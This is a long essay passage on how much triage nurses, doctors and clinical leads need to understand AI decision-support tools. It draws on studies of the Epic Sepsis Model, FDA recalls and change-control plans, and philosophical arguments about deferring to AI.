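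Some philosophers argue that clinicians need at least a minimal account of how a machine reaches its conclusions, one that separates its processes from human ones. Words like "learning" and "recognising" can lead a nurse to imagine that the software has some idea of what a sick old woman is like. These philosophers are right that a nurse can't conclude from "80 per cent" that a patient can wait without knowing what the figure refers to. But she could learn that in a training session without learning how the network computed the figure. It would be enough to tell her that "of the patients the tool rated 80 per cent likely to be level 4, 71 per cent were level 4".

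A project to predict deaths from pneumonia has become a standard example in this debate. Its developers found that their most accurate model, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could wait would have delayed care for some of the patients in most danger. The developers instead chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

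Defenders of reliability reply that the network predicted deaths under the usual care, and that nobody should use such a prediction to decide who needs care without first testing it for that purpose. This is fair, but a test designed without asthma in mind might have missed the problem, so it helped that someone could inspect the pattern. Triage tools trained on outcomes carry the same risk. If nurses have always rushed a certain kind of patient to a doctor, most of those patients will have done well, and the records will make them look low-risk. Whoever develops or tests the tool has to look for this. The triage nurse needs to know only that a low score for such a patient is based on the patient getting the usual fast treatment.

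A tool that explains its ratings could also lead to better decisions even if it is less accurate by itself. In a hypothetical department with 100 emergencies, one tool flags 90 without explanation, and the nurses spot none of the other ten. A second tool flags only 87 but shows the facts behind each rating, and the nurses spot six of the 13 it missed, so the department catches 93. But explanations might just as easily persuade nurses to accept wrong ratings. A trial would have to compare nurses working with each tool, which is the kind of test the reliability view already recommends.

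### Three depths and one patient

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) develops an account of opacity from pragmatist assumptions. It seems right to apply a practical test to the nurse as well, by asking whether knowing more about the tool would have changed what she did.

Operating knowledge is the shallowest kind of understanding. A nurse who has it can enter the facts, read the suggested level and choose a different one. The nurse in the invented case could do all of this, but she accepted the 4 because she saw no reason to override it. If she had noticed that the screen had no field for medicines, she might have thought of the beta-blocker and seen a reason.

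Knowing the tool's limitations is a deeper level of understanding. Two limitations applied to the woman. The tool underrates the urgency of people over 75 with vague complaints, and it doesn't take medicines into account. Knowing either fact would have given the nurse reason to set the 4 aside and go through the paper scale's questions herself, and she would probably have arrived at a more urgent level. She wouldn't have needed to know what caused the fault. Perhaps the training records contained too few people like this woman, or the developers chose the wrong outcome to predict, but the nurse should do the same thing in either case.

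The deepest level is knowing how the model turns its inputs into a rating. Even if the nurse could have explained how a program combines hundreds of small decision trees into one prediction, she would have had no particular reason to worry about a weak 79-year-old. Two programs of the same design can have quite different faults if their developers trained them on different records. Access to the model itself would have been little help, because she would have had to read thousands of numbers while the patient waited.

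An explanation of each rating, like those TriageGO shows, would be more useful than a course on the model. If the invented tool had displayed "low urgency: normal temperature, blood pressure and heart rate", a nurse with beta-blockers in mind might have questioned the heart rate. Another nurse might have found the message reassuring, because it sounds like sensible clinical reasoning. Such an explanation lists only the facts the software used. It can't include what the daughter said, so it helps most when the nurse already knows what the software leaves out.

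Knowing the tool's limits is therefore the level of understanding that would most clearly have changed the decision. A rough idea of how the tool works is also useful, because no list of known faults is complete. A nurse who understands that the software was trained on past records and receives only what appears in its fields can suspect a fault that nobody has reported. For example, a normal reading could be a dangerous drop for a man whose blood pressure is usually very high. If the tool receives only today's reading, she can guess that it will miss this. Nurses can fairly be expected to understand this much, which takes minutes to teach, but knowing the mathematics would add almost nothing to their work at the triage desk.

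### What German medical students expect of themselves

Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, interviewed 15 German medical students in their fourth or fifth year about how well they would need to understand AI decision support tools. The video interviews took place in June and July 2021 and averaged just under an hour. The students discussed two imagined systems, one that guides a surgeon's cuts in the abdomen and one that forecasts the course of chronic kidney disease and helps plan treatment.

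All the students wanted scientific proof that a system benefits patients, but they disagreed about what else a doctor has to know. The researchers describe two ways of thinking. The doctor they call "the one relying" needs to know the system's advantages and risks, and that a proper authority has reviewed the evidence. One student admitted to having little interest in how a system worked as long as studies had shown that it did. The doctor they call "the one controlling" must check every recommendation against the individual patient. That takes a basic grasp of machine learning, knowledge of the data and its gaps, and some idea of how the system reached this particular recommendation. Some students combined the two views, and the researchers don't report how many leaned each way.

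The students who rely on the AI have a better argument than their lack of curiosity suggests. If a system makes fewer mistakes than a doctor, a doctor who keeps correcting it may do more harm than good. One student said it would be a bad decision to distrust the AI merely because its mistakes differ from one's own. But someone who trusts a system because of the evidence must also accept evidence that it does badly with certain patients. A relying doctor who had read the warning about patients over 75 would have no reason to accept the 4. The students' argument therefore requires doctors to know a tool's limits as well as whether an authority has approved it.

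The controlling students may be asking for a check that triage software can't provide. One wanted the surgical system to mark the structures it had identified before proposing a cut, so that a doctor could spot any it had misidentified. This works in surgery because the surgeon can look at the same structures. A triage rating is a forecast, and the nurse has nothing to check it against until the patient gets better or worse.

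Funer and colleagues trace the disagreement to different ideas of a doctor's role. The relying students want to do the least harm across all their patients and don't think a doctor is accountable for harm from a well-tested system if the patient knew the risks. The controlling students think a doctor owes each patient a separate check and is at fault for errors that a check would have caught. The students had limited clinical experience and were discussing imaginary products more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so their answers can't show how doctors behave. But practising doctors raise similar concerns. Gondocs and Dorfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists for *AI in medical diagnosis*, and responsibility and explainability were two of the four main themes.

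### What educators have proposed

Lists of competencies for clinicians who use AI have multiplied. Three of them start from different places and ask for different things.

*Responsibility beyond design* (Sand, Durán and Jongsma, 2021) is a conceptual paper that draws on published work and includes no survey. It distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns blame after something has gone wrong, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what people must do beforehand to prevent it. Medical schools and hospitals already express some forward-looking responsibilities as entrustable professional activities, which are tasks that a supervisor lets trainees do alone once they have shown, usually more than once, that they can. A trainee first watches, then works with a supervisor present, then with one who can come quickly, then with one who is at a distance or checks afterwards,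 and finally supervises others.

Sand and colleagues examined a list of ten such activities for radiologists and found no explicit mention of technical competence, in one of the most technical branches of medicine. They propose six additions for work with AI:

- telling patients how uncertain the system's results are
- judging whether an output is reasonable for the input
- knowing what data goes in and how good it is
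- noticing when one's own skills are fading
- remembering that a system trained to find one disease can't rule out others
- watching for changes in accuracy over time

Four of the six are mostly about limits, and none requires a doctor to understand the model's calculations. Durán and Jongsma, two of the authors, also defend opaque algorithms, which suggests that the reliability view is compatible with a demanding standard of training.

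A charge nurse could test a trainee's understanding of a triage tool with several simulated patients, including a weak 79-year-old on a beta-blocker whom the tool has rated 4. Watching what the trainee does would reveal more than asking her to recite the tool's weaknesses. Monitoring the tool's accuracy is harder to expect of a triage nurse, because she sees few of its misses and seldom learns what happened to those patients. She can report ratings that look odd, but only the department can measure accuracy.

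Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students*, used the Delphi method, in which experts separately rate a list of proposals over several rounds. After two rounds, all 21 proposed competencies had met the standard for agreement, with average importance scores between 4.25 and 4.84 out of 5. They include identifying biased outputs, changing an AI's plan when it conflicts with clinical reality, and explaining a tool's limitations to patients. Students are also expected to understand that the reasoning of large models can only partly be inspected.

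The figures make the consensus look more exact than it is. The paper puts the number of experts at 32 in some places and 51 in others, and the top five competencies in its summary differ from those in its results. In the results, the highest-ranked competency is that physicians should lead and AI should assist, and three of the top five are attitudes. Attitudes rank high partly because of how the weight was divided. Knowledge, skills and attitudes each received a third of the total, but there are only five attitudes, compared with eight items in each of the other groups. The average attitude therefore has a weight of 0.067, and the average knowledge item 0.042. The attitude in fifth place scored 0.063, which is below average for its own group. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that attitudes matter more than knowing where a tool fails.

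In *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) sort competencies by whether a person uses, develops or leads the use of AI, instead of proposing one list for everyone. They interviewed 13 Korean experts between October 2022 and October 2025. Users must understand where algorithms fail, question where the data came from and decide how much to delegate to the machine. Developers also have to validate systems and translate between clinicians and engineers. Leaders choose a system, oversee its use and set the rules for it. Seven of the 13 experts worked in dentistry or for dental AI companies, and the researchers describe their scheme as preliminary and in need of validation by others.

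Under all three proposals, clinicians should know where a tool fails. The proposals differ on whether everyone needs the same knowledge, and the Korean one is the most realistic for an emergency department. Sand and colleagues have in mind a specialist who reads the scan, judges the software and talks to the patient, but in triage several people share such work. None of the three proposals shows that clinicians who meet its standards make better decisions. They also largely leave out triage nurses. Sand and colleagues write about physicians, Gong and colleagues write about medical students, and Park and colleagues interviewed no nurses.

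### Why the depth depends on the job

*Meaningful Responsibilisation*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that doctors can fairly be held responsible for AI only in line with their expertise and professional role, and notes that their duties vary by specialisation. Within one department, how deeply a person must understand the tool depends on what they decide and how much time they have to decide it. The table applies this to the nurse, the doctor and the clinical lead (the senior clinician in charge of how the department uses the tool).

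| | Operating the tool | Its limits | Its inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse | Fluently, including how to change a rating | Those she can recognise in a patient at the desk | Which facts it receives, and that it learned from past records |
| Emergency doctor | Not needed if he only reads the levels | What each level means, and for whom a low one is weak evidence | The same outline as the nurse |
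| Clinical lead | Enough to know what the nurses see | Error rates for each group of patients, and whether the tests covered patients like the department's own | Enough to question the maker, or a colleague who can |

The nurse has a couple of minutes per patient, so she needs to know the tool's limits in a form she can apply on sight. A rule that patients over 75 with a vague complaint should be triaged again without the tool is more useful to her than a sensitivity of 77.5 per cent. The clinical lead needs the percentage to decide whether the problem is serious enough to justify such a rule or to stop using the tool. If the lead knew only the rule, she couldn't tell whether it was still needed after the maker changed the software. She also has weeks to find out, and can ask the maker for the test results.

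The doctor needs less detail about the tool than the nurse does, and a hospital might easily leave him out of the training because he never opens it. But he still needs some training, because he is the last person who could move the woman up the queue.

These depths of understanding don't correspond to seniority. An excellent clinical lead might be slow at the triage screen, and a nurse who had mastered the statistics would be no safer there if she couldn't recognise new confusion. Each depends on what the others know, so each has to be able to say where their own knowledge stops. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma call this epistemic humility in *Computer Says*, meaning a readiness to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge and share them with others. They add that it doesn't mean playing down one's expertise without good reason. A nurse who tells the doctor "the tool rated her 4, but I don't know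 how it handles someone on a beta-blocker" gives him a reason to see the woman sooner, even though she doesn't know whether the rating is wrong.

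## Keeping knowledge current as tools and evidence change

Suppose that in January the nurse in the invented case knew everything her job required about the triage tool. By June she could be wrong about it for any of four reasons, even if she had forgotten nothing.

Knowledge of a tool's faults can go out of date when the tool improves. If a software update fixed the fault with patients over 75, a nurse who kept triaging all of them by hand would be taking time that other patients needed.

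A tool's accuracy can change over time, which is called drift, if the patients or their records change while the software stays the same. For example, a nursing home might open nearby, or the hospital might start recording confusion in a field the tool doesn't read. Stroke units have the same problem with software that reads brain scans. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, advise monitoring such software for drift after a change of scanner or scanning protocol.

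Researchers might discover a fault that the tool has always had. The nurse's good opinion of it would then have been wrong from the start, though she had no reason to doubt it. The hospital might also change how it uses the tool, for example by raising the score at which the software flags a patient or by sending everyone at level 4 to a separate waiting area.

A maker who updates a tool or a manager who changes a setting knows about the change and can tell the nurse. Drift is harder to detect because nobody decides on it. People find it only if they measure the tool's accuracy again or notice that its ratings look odd.

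### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program, has gone through all four kinds of change. Epic Systems, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released it in 2018. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The program scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold.

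The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic put its sepsis model's "area under the curve" between 0.76 and 0.83. This figure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured only 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model gave no alert in 1,709 (67 per cent) of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

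Both sets of figures may be right. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and didn't count alerts as successes if they came after a clinician had acted. A model can do well by Epic's measure and still give staff little information they don't already have.

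The study didn't make the model worse, but it gave clinicians much better reason to distrust it. How strong that reason was depended on where they worked. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version gave scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The problem isn't limited to sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

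Meanwhile the patients had changed with the arrival of COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts before and after the first case. Three weeks before it, 9 per cent of patients set off an alert each day, and three weeks after it, 21 per cent did. The daily number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

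This looks like drift, but the researchers didn't measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a sound model would also have flagged a larger share of them. The nurses couldn't have known which explanation was right, but they could tell that something had changed, and reporting it was enough to make the hospital act.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a formula with fixed weights and the second as a model trained on each hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 visits in four health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92,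 and it outperformed the first version at every site. Epic told them that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second, so a doctor who changes jobs may find a different model under a familiar name.

Staff might not notice such an improvement from the alerts alone. In the 2021 study, the old version caught a third of sepsis cases at Michigan, and 12 per cent of its alerts were right. In the 2026 study, the researchers set the threshold so that the new version caught 60 per cent of cases, and at Michigan 13 per cent of alerts were right. The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Still, a nurse could have seen about seven false alarms for every true one with either version.

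The meaning of a score also differs between hospitals. Catching 60 per cent of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient who scored 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the new version's scores during the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. This matters for triage because at Michigan 30 per cent of patients with sepsis already met the definition within that hour, without a blood count.

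### Updates approved in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device before it goes on sale. Makers of AI devices often want to retrain them on new data later, and submitting a new application for every change would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets a maker describe its intended changes in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

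FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version recommends the same three parts. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the guidance covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application.

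*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The updated version had to reach the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity that the original had met. Its makers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and check that it did no worse than the original in subgroups of patients. Such plans are still unusual. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one.

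A good plan gives a hospital reason to think an update is safe, but a nurse also needs to know whether the tool now misses different kinds of patients. The tool in the earlier example of 2,000 arrivals missed ten of 100 emergencies, nine of them in people aged 75 or over. Suppose an updated version also missed ten, but five in each age group. Its overall sensitivity would still be 90 per cent, but it would be safer for older patients and more dangerous for younger ones. A nurse who had learned to double-check only the older patients would now overlook half the misses. Subgroup tests like Fibresolve's should reveal the change if the maker tests the right subgroups, but the nurse won't benefit unless someone tells her the result.

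### Recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route.

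An estimated 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5 per cent within three years and 8.2 per cent within five. The risk of a first recall therefore fell from about 3.4 per cent in the first year to below 1 per cent a year in the fourth and fifth. Hospitals that buy a tool as soon as it comes out will be using it when a recall is most likely and their staff know it least. The figures leave out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so they understate how often clinicians need to update their knowledge.

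Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The most commonly reported problems, which affected 12 of the recalled devices, concerned how people used the device, including in ways the maker hadn't expected. Devices with such problems had about three times the risk of recall, but with so few recalls the true figure could be anything from no increase to more than tenfold.

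Ren and colleagues also searched an American database of problem reports and a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either for 826 of the 903 devices, yet 22 of those 826 were recalled, just over half of all the recalled devices. A hospital that found nothing about a device would have had some reassurance, since 2.7 per cent of such devices were recalled compared with 4.8 per cent of the whole list, but it would have been unwise to stop looking.

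### Hearing nothing

In most weeks a nurse hears nothing about her triage tool and keeps using it, assuming that someone would have told her if anything important had changed. Goldberg examined this kind of inference in "If that were true I would have heard about it by now" (2011). He says in a note to *Should have known* that he tried there to identify the topics on which we can reasonably expect news from others to reach us, and how quickly.

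How strongly silence suggests that nothing has changed depends on the topic and on how fast news about it travels. If a country's president had resigned this morning, most people there would know by tonight, because reporters watch for such things and everyone repeats them. Few people watch triage software. Silence about it is good evidence only if someone is looking for changes and reporting them, the reports reach the nurse in a form she will notice, and enough time has passed for this to happen. Owen's hospital had left him off the mailing list, so he would have heard nothing whether or not his tool had changed, and silence gave him no evidence either way.

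Some invented figures show how much difference the channel makes. Suppose that any six-month period has a 30 per cent chance of a material change, meaning one that should alter how the nurse uses the tool. Of 1,000 such periods, 300 would have a change and 700 would not. Assume also that nobody sends false alarms, so she hears nothing when nothing has changed.

| Chance that news of a change reaches her | Periods with a change she doesn't hear about | All periods in which she hears nothing | Chance that silence hides a change |
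|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 50% | 150 | 850 | About 18% |
| 95% | 15 | 715 | About 2% |

A clinician who hears nothing from a channel meant to alert her to changes can reasonably get on with her job if the channel works 95 per cent of the time, but she should be only slightly reassured if it works half the time.

The people who run a notification system may not notice that it misses about half of all changes, because each step seems to work well. Suppose somebody detects 80 per cent of material changes, the maker announces 90 per cent of those, the hospital forwards 80 per cent of the announcements, and the nurse reads 80 per cent of what she is sent. She would learn of only about 46 per cent of the changes.

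The doubt also grows over time. If each six-month period is independent of the others, a nurse with the 50 per cent channel who has heard nothing for two years has about a 54 per cent chance of having missed at least one change. With the 95 per cent channel, the chance is about 8 per cent, so never checking is unsafe even with a good channel.

How often a tool changes matters as much as how reliably news of changes reaches its users. Goldberg's lawyer, Minh, worked in an area of law that seldom changed, so hearing of no changes was better evidence for him that there were none than it would be for the nurse, though he still turned out to be wrong. If recalls were the only changes that mattered, a nurse with a fairly new tool would start from about a 1.7 per cent chance of one in six months, based on Lee and colleagues' figures, and hearing nothing through even the poor channel would lower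 that to below 1 per cent. The 30 per cent figure assumes that the tool's maker updates it often and the hospital keeps adjusting it.

The same reasoning applies when there is no alert. Patient Safety Solutions reports a negative predictive value of 95 per cent for the first Epic model in the Michigan study, which means that 95 per cent of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis. But 93 per cent of all the patients didn't have it. By the study's counts, the absence of an alert lowered the chance of sepsis only from 6.6 to 5.4 per cent, so a doctor who had been worried about a patient should have stayed almost as worried.

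### Oxygen and premature babies

Smith's doctor damaged a baby's eyes because he hadn't read a journal, but the real history of oxygen and blindness suggests that keeping up takes more than reading. Retrolental fibroplasia, now called retinopathy of prematurity, is an overgrowth of blood vessels in the eyes of premature babies that can blind them. Day (1980), in *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, cites an estimate that the disease blinded some 10,000 babies between 1941 and about 1956.

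Doctors had sensible reasons for giving oxygen. Most premature babies who died seemed to die of breathing trouble, and babies who breathed irregularly settled down when given extra oxygen. Young animals could live in pure oxygen. When the blindness appeared, researchers published more than 50 mistaken explanations, including a virus. Many doctors believed oxygen could treat the disease. A doctor who followed the latest findings in those years could have changed practice several times, and at some points would have given more oxygen to babies it was blinding.

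Misleading evidence from one hospital also suggested that oxygen was harmless. Charity Hospital in New Orleans, which had the largest nursery in the country, kept every incubator connected to an oxygen tank for weeks, yet it had none of the blindness. Paediatricians took some time to work out why. Staff left the incubators' slats open, and nurses had to lift the lid to feed or dress a baby, so much of the oxygen must have escaped. The babies probably breathed little extra oxygen, but staff seldom measured how much was inside. A modern hospital could make the same mistake by copying another's triage software without asking how the staff there use it.

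The Cooperative Study, a randomised trial in 18 hospitals, settled the main question by comparing the usual amount of oxygen with less. One baby who entered the trial in July 1953 was randomly assigned to the usual treatment, spent 28 days in an incubator at 50 per cent oxygen, and went blind. Day credits the study with ending the epidemic and disproving the belief that 40 per cent oxygen was completely safe.

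The trial's organisers were right to measure survival as well as blindness. A hospital that had learned only that oxygen blinds babies might have cut it as far as possible for all of them, including those who needed it to live. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict limit spared ten babies in every 1,000 from blindness but caused five more deaths. A study that counted only blindness would have made the limit look like a success. The trial also left some cases unexplained. By 1980 a specialist was estimating that about 500 babies a year still left intensive care with impaired sight. Some babies had oxygen for weeks and kept their sight, while a few who were never given oxygen lost some of theirs.

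Keeping up therefore means weighing new findings as well as reading them. A clinical lead who reads a study of a triage tool should check that it tested the version her hospital runs, on patients like her own, and see what the researchers counted as an error. If she had switched off the second Epic model because of the 2021 figures, she would have discarded a better program on evidence about its predecessor. Buying Infermedica because of Boğa's mortality result would have meant relying on inconsistent numbers.

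She should also ask how acting on the finding would affect other patients. In the example of 2,000 arrivals, the tool did not flag 297 people aged 75 or over, nine of whom were emergencies. Moving all 297 up the queue would get those nine seen sooner, but it would also rush 288 people who could have waited and make everyone else wait longer. Having a nurse re-triage only the older patients with vague complaints would be much less disruptive, and the department could easily stop if the warning proved wrong. A fairly weak finding can justify a small, reversible precaution like that, but abandoning the tool should require stronger evidence unless the fault is very dangerous.

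### When to look again

A department needs some reviews on fixed dates, because a tool's performance can drift without warning, and a lack of notices may mean only that the mailing list is broken. At each review, someone should confirm which version and settings are in use, check for new studies and notices at the source, and compare recent ratings with what happened to the patients, separately for each age group. Since recalls are most common in the first year, a review every three months at first and every six months after that would be a reasonable start. Reviews take staff time, so a department might space them further apart for a tool that has proved stable.

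An update or a recall should prompt a review before the next scheduled date. When the maker updates the tool, the department has to check whether its advice to staff still holds, preferably before anyone uses the new version on a patient. A recall is more urgent, because the department has to decide whether to stop using the tool until the maker fixes it. The fix may take a long time. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues found, 108 were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

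An unexplained miss is the hardest prompt to interpret. Suppose the tool rates a man of 50 at level 4 and he collapses in the waiting room. If a known limitation explains the rating, the department should find out why nobody allowed for it. If not, the miss may be the first sign of a new fault, or it may fall within the tool's usual error rate. A tool with a sensitivity of 90 per cent misses ten emergencies in 100 on average. Finding 14 misses in the next 100 emergencies would prove little, because chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in eight. Chance would produce 20 or more only about one time in 500. But the department may not know to check for misses until a nurse reports the man's collapse.

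## Relying on a tool, disagreeing with it and staying able to judge

A nurse who knows her triage tool's limits still has to decide how much weight to give each rating. If the tool makes fewer mistakes than she does, there is a serious argument for simply following it.

### The argument for deferring

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch begin with a general practitioner who isn't sure how to read a scan. She should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more about such scans and makes fewer mistakes with them. They expect doctors to be in the same position with advanced AI one day.

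1. A practitioner who knows of a source that is more knowledgeable, more accurate and more reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and bring her own verdicts into line with it.
2. In some areas of medicine, AI systems will eventually surpass even the best practitioners in all these respects.
3. A system that surpasses specialists in everything that makes them experts to the general practitioner is itself an expert to the specialists.
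4. So practitioners in those areas will have an obligation, other things being equal, to follow the system.

Bjerring and Busch's conclusion concerns future systems. They set aside present problems, such as the lack of any requirement that developers publish the situations in which their systems fail. They also allow that a doctor might be excused from following the system, since she may have practical know-how that nobody can build into software, or her patient may have a right to refuse AI-assisted care. They don't welcome the conclusion, because they think following an opaque system conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together.

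*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) gives a practical reason for deferring to AI. Hospitals want medical AI partly to reduce human error, and they won't achieve this if clinicians prefer their own intuitions whenever these conflict with the AI's output. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a stronger view called AI preemptionism, on which the output of a sufficiently reliable system should replace the user's own reasons instead of adding to them. A nurse who followed this view would set the beta-blocker aside instead of weighing it against the tool's rating of 4.

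### Where the more accurate judge does worse

A tool that is more accurate on average isn't necessarily more accurate for every patient. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are over 75 and have vague complaints. The table shows how many patients receive the correct triage level under three policies.

| Policy | 900 other patients | 100 older patients with vague complaints | All 1,000 |
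|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse decides alone | 774 | 80 | 854 |
| The nurse always follows the tool | 837 | 60 | 897 |
| The nurse follows the tool except for the older patients | 837 | 80 | 917 |

The tool does better than the nurse overall, but she does best by following it for most patients and using her own judgement for the older ones. Bjerring and Busch could accept this, because their first premise can apply to each kind of patient separately. But clinicians would then have to know where the tool does badly to tell when to defer, so the argument for deference gives them a further reason to learn its limits. It also counts against overriding the tool on a hunch. If the nurse relied on her own judgement for 100 of the younger patients, she would get about seven more wrong than if she followed the tool.

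Clinicians may also have evidence that the tool lacks. In the earlier example of 2,000 arrivals, nine of the 297 unflagged patients aged 75 or over were emergencies, or about 3 per cent. Suppose that relatives say "not herself" about 60 per cent of the emergencies in this group and 10 per cent of the others. They would then say it about roughly five emergencies and 29 other patients, so the remark raises the chance of an emergency from 3 to about 16 per cent. Even if the tool had correctly assessed all the information it received, the nurse would have good reason to move the woman up. But if the software has already taken the patient's age into account, raising the level again for age would count it twice.

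A study of eye scans that Bjerring and Busch cite suggests how much patient histories and notes can matter. The AI system made errors in 5.5 per cent of its referral recommendations, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 per cent for the two best specialists. The differences between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had these records, as they normally would.

A deeper objection is that a tool can't be an authority. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, borrow a definition on which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. Few medical tools deserve that deference, because clinicians usually have to weigh the output against other facts about the patient. Popowicz holds that medical authority rests on skill in medical enquiry. One could argue from this that software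 that finds correlations in old records is an instrument and not an authority, because it doesn't investigate what makes people ill. This argument matters more for treatment than for triage, since a nurse can know that a patient mustn't wait without knowing what is wrong with him.

Hatherley worries that patients can rely on AI but can't trust it. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday without trusting her to. In the philosophical accounts Hatherley surveys, trusting someone involves believing that they mean well or ought to help, and a machine has neither goodwill nor obligations. In Goldberg's terms, people can predict what a triage tool will do, but they can't have legitimate expectations of it. A patient in the waiting room does have such expectations of the nurse. The nurse may meet them best by following an accurate tool, but she is still responsible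 for meeting them.

### Nudges and dependence

Hirmiz (2024), in *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, argues that these systems are not clinicians' superiors, inferiors or peers, and proposes calling them "epistemic nudges". This most naturally means that an output should prompt a clinician to think again but leave the conclusion to her. This works well when the tool suggests a more urgent level than the triage nurse had in mind. She can take the pulse again, ask about medicines and then decide.

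Treating the tool's output as a nudge to look again works less well when the output is reassuring. The 4 in the invented case gave the nurse a reason to stop looking, and discouraging a second look can do more harm than prompting an unnecessary one. The idea of a nudge also leaves open what the nurse should do if she looks again and finds nothing new. If the tool is usually right when they disagree about patients of that kind, she should usually follow it, and her final decision will be the same as if she had deferred.

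Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) argue in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* that when clinicians in life-critical settings can't assess an output on the spot, they are morally obliged to comply with it. Ignoring it would mean taking a moral risk they couldn't justify at the time. Suppose the triage tool puts a young man with a headache at level 2 and the nurse can see nothing wrong with him. She can't find out whether the software has detected a real problem. If she sends him to the waiting room and he dies, "he looked fine to me" will be a poor defence, so she accepts level 2. She is formally free to choose another level, but she can't responsibly do so.

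A low rating from the software puts less pressure on a triage nurse to agree, because moving a patient up seldom endangers that patient. But it delays others, so she can't do it for everyone. She can also check the rating herself by working through the questions on the paper scale, though nurses would lose that check if the hospital stopped training them to use it.

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven think that a suitably designed working environment for clinicians can address the problem. Starke and colleagues likewise suggest designing AI systems to display humility, although they deny that a machine can have virtues. For the invented tool, a simple way to do this would be to show "medicines not considered" on the screen, so that the nurse would know to check them while the patient was still in front of her.

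### Passing on a verdict as one's own

In Jennifer Lackey's example, mentioned earlier, an oncologist learned her patient's diagnosis only from a competent colleague, who reviewed the tests but gave no details. Lackey accepts that the oncologist knows the diagnosis, because the colleague is reliable, but thinks the oncologist still shouldn't assert it as she does, because someone who speaks as an expert needs more than another person's word.

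Suppose the daughter in the waiting room stops the emergency doctor and asks whether her mother can safely wait. He glances at the 4 on his screen and says, "Yes, she isn't urgent." The daughter will take this for a doctor's opinion, but he has only repeated the software's rating and couldn't give her a reason for it if she asked.

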